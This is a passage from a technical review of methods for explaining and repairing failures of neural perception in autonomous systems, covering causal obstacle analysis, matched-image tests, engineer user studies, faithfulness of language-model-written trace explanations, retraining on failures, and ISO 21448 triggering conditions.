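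One-at-a-time tests also miss redundant causes, such as the missed detection and the wrong threshold in the braking example. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) measures how much each object matters to a simulated self-driving car by removing the objects one at a time. If two vehicles each block the car's way, both seem irrelevant because removing either one leaves the other in place. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds each object to an empty scene, which reveals both. But this method can't find objects that matter only in combination.

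Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, look for sets of objects instead. They call a set of obstacles sufficient if it reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, and necessary if removing it changes the outcome. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may do the same. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 didn't change the outcome because obstacle 1 could take its place, but removing both did. A sufficient set is useful for creating more failures of the same type, and a necessary set for learning how to avoid them.

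Finding such sets can require many simulations, because 19 obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. Yaacov and colleagues first remove 50 random groups of obstacles and note which removals change the outcome. An obstacle ranks high if it belongs to a small group whose removal changed the outcome. They then remove obstacles in order of rank until the outcome changes, and put back any that weren't needed for the change. In the hardest setting, this took 2,305 runs, compared with 3,169 for trying the smallest sets first. The outcome also counts as changed if the car hits a different obstacle, so removing a necessary set doesn't guarantee a safe run.

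### Matching images that cannot be rendered again

An engineer can't change the color of a car in a recorded test drive, but can search existing images for pairs that are nearly alike in every recorded feature except the suspected one. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) call this a counterfactual analysis in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, although it creates no new scenes. They used simulated images but avoided re-rendering them because of the computation required.

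They took 7,394 images from the CARLA simulator and trained DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". Their table has 24,424 rows, one per pedestrian. Each row records the pedestrian's distance, how much of it was visible, its number of pixels, its size and position in the image, and which of the simulator's 3D figures it was. The performance score, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the pixels the network labelled as the pedestrian and the true ones.

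The question was whether some figures are harder to recognise than others. To compare two figures, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Rescale every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pedestrian with the rarer figure, find the most similar pedestrian with the other figure, ignoring the figure itself.
3. Discard the pair if the two are more than 0.2 apart.
4. Average the differences in score over the remaining pairs.

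Figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores. The table compares them with the four best figures:

| Better figure | Lead over figure 9, all images | Lead over figure 9, matched | Lead over figure 23, all images | Lead over figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

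Matching removes most or all of figure 9's disadvantage, so the network probably did badly on figure 9 because that figure tended to appear in difficult circumstances. Matching increases figure 23's disadvantage, so the figure itself is a likely cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that generating more images of figure 23 could help, but that more images of figure 9 would not. They don't retrain the network to test this.

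Pedestrians with figure 4 that resembled one with figure 9 had an average score of 0.41, while the others with figure 4 averaged 0.60. The network therefore performed poorly even on a "good" figure in the circumstances typical of figure 9. The paper doesn't identify these circumstances, so they are the next thing to investigate.

This finding warrants caution because the researchers left out all pedestrians that the network missed completely, which are the most dangerous failures, and measured performance on the training images. They also matched on the number of pixels. If figure 9 is a small person, its size partly explains why it is hard to see, and matching on pixels removes that part of the effect.

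Uncontrolled data can sometimes give nearly the same answer as a paired test. Foster and colleagues took two driving systems that had learned to drive a Lincoln and switched them to a small BMW. They scored each run from 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian to 1 for no infraction. When both cars drove every route, the BMW lowered the average score by 0.111 for one system and 0.112 for the other. When the two cars drove different halves of the routes, the estimated drops were 0.115 and 0.102. Splitting the routes this way works only if neither car gets the harder ones.

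### From a cause in the scene to a fault in the network

These tests cover only features that somebody has recorded or can set. Matched images may still differ in ways that the table omits.

An instrumental variable can sometimes compensate for a missing record. It is a third variable *Z* that affects the outcome *Y* only through the feature *X* and has no link to the unrecorded confounder. In a linear system,

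effect of *X* on *Y* = (effect of *Z* on *Y*) / (effect of *Z* on *X*)

Foster and colleagues used this to estimate how much computing time CARLA needs per simulated second. They took route length as *Z* and used no data on the amount of traffic. For one driving system, they got 4.47 seconds, compared with 4.52 when they adjusted for logged traffic. But they also got 4.52 when they used neither *Z* nor the traffic adjustment, so there was almost no confounding for the method to remove.

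Even a well-established cause in the scene may explain little. The stationary vehicle caused the 13 collisions in Cercola and colleagues' test, but it doesn't follow that the network failed to register it. They considered three possibilities: the network doesn't register the obstacle, it can't plan a stop, or it registers the obstacle but this doesn't affect the plan enough.

To test whether the network was failing to detect obstacles, researchers trained a simple classifier to detect them from the network's internal values in simulated scenes. The classifier was almost always right, yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the planned path ran into it. To test whether the network was unable to plan a stop, they left its weights unchanged but steered its path generator with the obstacle's exact position. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake, collisions fell from 13 to none,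 so the network can plan a stop.

On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed its planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The network therefore seems to base its planned speed mainly on how fast the car has been going. The comparison is rough because blank images and a missing speed history are both unusual inputs and may not be equally disruptive. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Still, training the network to recognise stopped cars better would probably not address the cause of the collisions.

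A scene feature doesn't by itself identify a gap in the training data either. Resnick and colleagues give different explanations for the features that their detector handled poorly. Bicycles were rare in the data they had based their scenes on. Cars facing the camera were rare because of how the simulator directs traffic. For the Cybertruck, they blame the labels, because large vehicles hide others and the program that draws the true boxes doesn't account for this well. More images of trucks labelled by the same program would contain the same errors.

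## Do the explanations help engineers understand and repair the system?

A correct explanation is useful only if an engineer can understand it and act on it. Most research on how well engineers understand explanations concerns conventional models, and engineers struggle even with these, although every variable has a name and every rule is written down.

### Why raw counterexamples are hard to read

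A model checker is a tool that checks a mathematical model of a system against a temporal-logic formula. Its counterexample is a sequence of states, each with a list of variables and their values. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, reviewed 116 publications on making such sequences easier to interpret. They give five reasons why engineers find it difficult to get from the sequence to the fault:

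- The sequence is often long and cryptic.
- Some of its states have nothing to do with the error.
- Some of the variables have no connection to the violated requirement.
- Engineers have to search by hand, which is slow and error-prone.
- The sequence shows a symptom, while the fault itself is hidden in the model.

Shortening the sequence makes it easier to read, but the engineer still has to find the fault in the model, and many methods give little help with that. Of the 81 publications that turned the sequence into a diagram, text or table, 34 did not relate the result to the engineer's original model or program. Only one of the 116 publications reviewed dealt with real-time requirements, such as TaxiNet's 10-second limit. The review also found a lack of user studies, so there is little evidence that these explanations help the people they are meant for.

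### A before-and-after test at Bosch

The same researchers then ran a user study at Bosch, a car parts supplier. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers, all with some experience of formal methods. Thirty of them (73%) found it at least slightly hard to identify formal requirements that contradict each other. Of the 39 who gave an opinion, 30 (77%) found it at least slightly hard to understand the contradiction, including seven of the 11 who rated themselves experts.

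In an experiment, thirteen engineers also had to work out why the requirements for a system's components did not guarantee the requirement for the whole system. They first analysed a simple airbag system using the model checker's raw output, in which the researchers had highlighted the contradictory requirements. After watching a video about the explanation method, they used it to analyse a more complex power steering system.

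The steering system has two channels, and one must always be the master while the other is the slave. The explanation listed the two conflicting requirements in language close to English, along with the component each belonged to. It also marked the faulty state in the sequence and showed that the primary channel was "passive" there when it should have been "master".

| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (steering) |
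|---|---|---|
| Found both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Found all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct repair | 4 | 9 |
| Described the expected behaviour correctly | 4 | 7 |

For the raw output, the figures for reasons and repairs cover only the five engineers who found at least some of the inconsistent requirements.

The increase in correct repairs is encouraging because the steering system was harder. Seven engineers rated it as difficult, while 11 had said that the airbag system was not difficult. But everybody saw the raw output first, and no control group did both tasks with raw output, so practice and the video may account for some of the improvement. The explanation also revealed part of the answer to some questions by showing the value that the faulty variable should have had, yet only seven engineers described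 the expected behaviour correctly.

All 13 participants agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the inconsistency. Two of them had not given the correct reason for it, and four had not proposed a correct repair, so confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A good opinion of the method also did not mean that engineers would adopt it. Five of the nine who said whether they would use it in their own projects said they would not, mostly because it did not fit their existing tools and processes.

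Neither the review nor the Bosch study concerns neural perception. An engineer who learns that the steering channel was passive at the wrong moment can look up the requirement that allowed this and change it. In the orange-car crash, an equally clear explanation could show that the lane change began because the estimated distance was 14.5 instead of 30, but the engineer could not look up a written rule that explains why the network produced 14.5. The Bosch results are therefore relevant to the part of the trace outside the network, where signals are named and the controller follows rules.

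### Do people form correct beliefs about a vision model?

To explain the network's own failures, engineers often look at a group of failing images and describe what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions are correct.

The researchers trained an object detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, then searched the images of each type of object for groups in which the detector often missed that object. As a baseline, the researchers also drew random sets of missed objects. Fifteen people looked at 20 images from each group and described where they thought the detector did badly. A description might be "stop signs in snow". They wrote 180 descriptions in total.

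Earlier evaluations had often stopped at this point and judged a group by whether its images shared a description. Johnson and colleagues checked every description on a new sample of images. They used CLIP to rank candidate photographs by similarity to the description, picked out up to 40 that really matched, and measured the detector's accuracy on them. The performance gap is

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that match the description

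A description counts as correct if the share of objects the detector finds is lower in images that match the description than overall, by more than a chosen threshold such as 0.2. In the paper's example, the detector finds 70% of the objects overall but only 33% in the matching images, so the gap is 0.37 and the description counts as correct.

People were more likely to write correct descriptions for groups from either algorithm than for random failures, which is good evidence that sorting the failures helps. But descriptions that matched more of the images in a group were not significantly more or less likely to be correct. Different people also often described the same group differently.

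A description can fit nearly every image in a group of failures and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a detector misses 20 stop signs, of which 18 are in snow and all 20 are small and far away. Most people will write "snow" because it is easier to notice than size or distance, but the detector may find nearby signs in snow without difficulty.

The study was small and could have missed a weak association. The test of each description is also imprecise. With 40 matching images and 100 comparison images, the 95% margin of error on a gap of 0.2 is about 0.18, so some descriptions near the threshold will be misclassified. Even so, the study gives engineers a good reason to have several people describe each group independently and to test every description on new images before collecting data or changing the system. Finding 40 matching photographs for a test takes far less work than collecting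 a training set based on a wrong description.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a long trace into a short, readable paragraph, but that paragraph may be unfaithful, meaning that it makes claims the trace doesn't support. An engineer who needs the paragraph probably can't easily check it by reading the trace.

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, measured faithfulness for digital chip designs. Their tool extracts the violated property, a short piece of the trace and the most relevant signal changes, and asks a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) what went wrong. They tested it on eight counterexamples from four designs. Before running the model, they wrote down the correct answers by hand. An explanation counted as faithful only if it met four conditions:

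1. It gives the clock cycle in which the property fails.
2. It identifies the key signal.
3. It puts the failure in the right class of mechanism.
4. It makes no claims about signals that the trace doesn't support.

| | Original prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt, with hints for the two hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct signal | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
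| Correct mechanism | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| No unsupported signals | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Faithful overall | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

With the original prompt, five of the eight explanations were wrong about the time or the mechanism, although all of them included the right signals. An engineer skimming such an explanation would recognise the signals and might trust the rest.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the new prompt states the step at which the property fails, so the model only has to repeat it. The prompt also describes each class of failure more clearly, which is a more useful change. The researchers tested it on cases whose errors they had already seen, and added case-specific hints for the two hardest. Even if the other six cases had been new, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.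 The researchers deliberately inserted the faults that caused all eight failures, and they plan to test the tool on failures from real development work.

One of the model's typical mistakes was to give the cycle in which the signals first diverged from their correct values instead of the cycle in which the property failed. For debugging a closed-loop system, the earlier cycle may be more useful. In the orange-car crash, the distance estimate was wrong before the car got too close to an obstacle and violated the specification. A test of explanations for perception failures should require both times.

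It should also check claims about causes. A language model given the trace and one camera frame of the crash might write: "The network mistook the orange car for cones because of its colour, so the lane change began too early." This (invented) sentence contains several claims that require different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The lane change began too early | True distance and controller mode in the trace |
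| A wrong distance estimate triggered it | Estimated and true distance in the trace |
| The network detected the car instead of the cones | The network's output for that frame |
| The colour was the reason | Repeated runs with the car repainted |

A reader can't tell from the wording that the last claim has the least support. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' fourth condition would not exclude that claim either, because the condition covers only unsupported claims about signals.

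Mozumder and colleagues come closest to a check of this kind for perception, because they used image editing to test features that a vision-language model had named. But they measured how dangerous each feature was, not whether the model had described each image pair accurately.

### Retraining squeezeDet on its own failures

Engineers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps them repair the system. Dreossi and colleagues tried this in the 2018 study that introduced the error table. They trained squeezeDet on 1,500 generated road images. On 750 test images from the same generator, its average precision was 0.985 and its average recall was 0.984. Dreossi and colleagues then searched for images that it got wrong.

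The researchers compared four ways of searching: uniform random sampling, a Halton sequence, cross-entropy sampling, and random sampling that required failures to be at least 0.5 apart on the distance measure for scenes. Each method produced 1,500 failures, half for the training set and half for a test set. The baseline was standard augmentation, which alters existing training images without looking for failures. Here, the researchers cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original images.

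The next table shows results on a test set that mixes failures from all four methods. The figures are averages over five experiments.

| Images used for retraining | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Standard augmentation | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| 750 failures, uniform sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| 750 failures, Halton sequence | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| 750 failures, cross-entropy sampling | 0.784 | 0.787 |
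| 750 failures, kept apart by distance | 0.767 | 0.882 |

Training on failures worked much better than standard augmentation. With cross-entropy sampling, the network reported fewer false cars but still missed many real ones, possibly because active samplers tend to return similar failures, which gave the network less variety to learn from. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the Halton sequence tends to do best on both measures, but their figures don't fully support this. They report that the Halton sequence raised recall by an average of 14.57 percentage points over the five test sets, but the results they list for those sets give an average of 13.3, which is less than the 14.6 for uniform sampling.

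Part of the improvement may not come from the added images, because the test sets contain only images that the original network got wrong. Another network trained on the same 1,500 images would make slightly different mistakes, so it would probably do better on these sets without any new data. The paper does not report this comparison. The effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because standard augmentation would also benefit from it and gained only 5 or 6 points.

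The researchers also repeated the cycle of searching for failures and retraining the network. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They take the longer searches as an informal sign that the network was becoming more reliable. Performance on the original test images did not suffer, and after three rounds the best network had a precision and recall of about 0.997 on them.

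### Did the error table make the repair more efficient?

None of these repairs used an explanation, because the samplers needed only information about which images had failed. In a separate experiment, Dreossi and colleagues generated 250 images from the parts of the feature space that their error-table analysis had identified. The network retrained with these images did about as well as one trained with 750 failures from uniform sampling. They present this as evidence that using error tables can produce the same improvement with a third of the images.

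To support that claim, they would need to show that 250 failures chosen without the error table do worse. The experiment has no such control, but their repeated cycles contain something close to one. In the first cycle, they added different numbers of uniformly sampled failures, including 255 and 750. The test set was different, so only the rows within each half of this table are comparable:

| Test set | Images added | Precision | Recall |
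|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform failures, first experiment | None | 0.617 | 0.743 |
| | 750 uniform failures | 0.763 | 0.867 |
| | 250 images from the error-table analysis | 0.749 | 0.866 |
| Uniform failures, first cycle | None | 0.696 | 0.798 |
| | 750 uniform failures | 0.800 | 0.915 |
| | 255 uniform failures | 0.820 | 0.922 |

In the first cycle, 255 failures chosen without using any explanation worked at least as well as 750. The small number of images needed in the error-table experiment is therefore not evidence that the analysis had found the right features. The benefit of extra failures may simply level off after the first few hundred.

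### A fair test of an explanation by retraining

Retraining can improve a network for several reasons unrelated to the explanation. The new images add variety regardless of what they show. They also make training longer if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Dreossi and colleagues trained every network for 65 passes, so a network with 2,250 images processed 50% more images than one with 1,500. The new network also starts from different random choices, so it makes different mistakes.

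A fair test adds the same number of images to each training set and gives each network the same amount of training. Only the way of choosing the images differs. An engineer then measures failures on fresh scenes, some of which match the explanation and some of which don't. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Images added | Failure rate in scenes that match | Failure rate elsewhere |
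|---|---|---|
| None, retrained from a new random start | 19% | 4% |
| 500 random scenes | 14% | 3% |
| 500 random failures | 10% | 3% |
| 500 scenes that match the explanation | 4% | 4% |

Of the 15-point drop from 19% in the first row to 4% in the last, the third row shows that random failures alone account for 9 points. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate the explanation's effect. The remaining 6 points are evidence for the explanation, provided that they persist over several training runs.

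This control is rare, but the TaxiNet researchers came close to it. They compared three kinds of images by adding the same number of each to a training set, and the images chosen using the diagnosis did worst.

Even if an explanation clearly led to a better repair, that would not prove it had found the cause. In the example of the advertising screen, an engineer who blamed the low sun and added 500 low-sun scenes from the same program would also add the screen's glare, so the failures would drop. Adding low-sun scenes without the screen would expose the mistake, because the failures would continue.

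A correct explanation may also lead to no improvement if the network is too small to learn the difficult scenes, if the new labels are wrong, or if the real fault is in the controller. A failed repair is a reason to recheck the explanation, but not enough to reject it.

### Triggering conditions in safety standards

Safety engineers also need explanations to document known weaknesses and what they did about them. For cars, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a network misjudging a distance in low sun. One participant in Kaleeswaran and colleagues' Bosch survey contrasted SOTIF with functional safety, which deals with electrical and electronic failures.

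The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It distinguishes this condition from the functional insufficiency it exposes, which is a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance. A manufacturer that follows the standard identifies possible triggering conditions, judges whether the risk from them is acceptable, and tests the system again after any change. Besides retraining, the manufacturer can change the sensors or restrict where the system may operate.

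The different forms of explanation supply different parts of such a record. For the orange-car crash, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Explanation that can supply it | Orange-car crash |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Scene rule, confirmed by changing one feature at a time | An orange car behind traffic cones (unconfirmed) |
| Functional insufficiency | Network output compared with the true values | Estimated distance of 14.5 instead of 30 |
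| Hazardous behaviour | Trace and specification | Lane change starts too early, and the car crashes |
| How often the condition occurs | Rule combined with data on real driving | Unknown |
| Effect of the repair | New tests in matching scenes, with a control | Unknown |

A triggering condition describes a scene, so a heatmap or a set of pixels can't fill the first row by itself, though it can provide evidence about the insufficiency. A cluster of failing photographs needs a tested description before it can fill the row. SEDE's expressions for head and light angles are already in a suitable form.

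In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component should operate, using parameters and their ranges. Applicants must also decide which data to record in service so that safety assessment can continue after approval. A rule about cloud, time of day or position on the runway fits the format of parameters and ranges well. But it can serve as an operating limit only if the aircraft can measure those features in flight or on the ground and the rule has both high recall and high precision.
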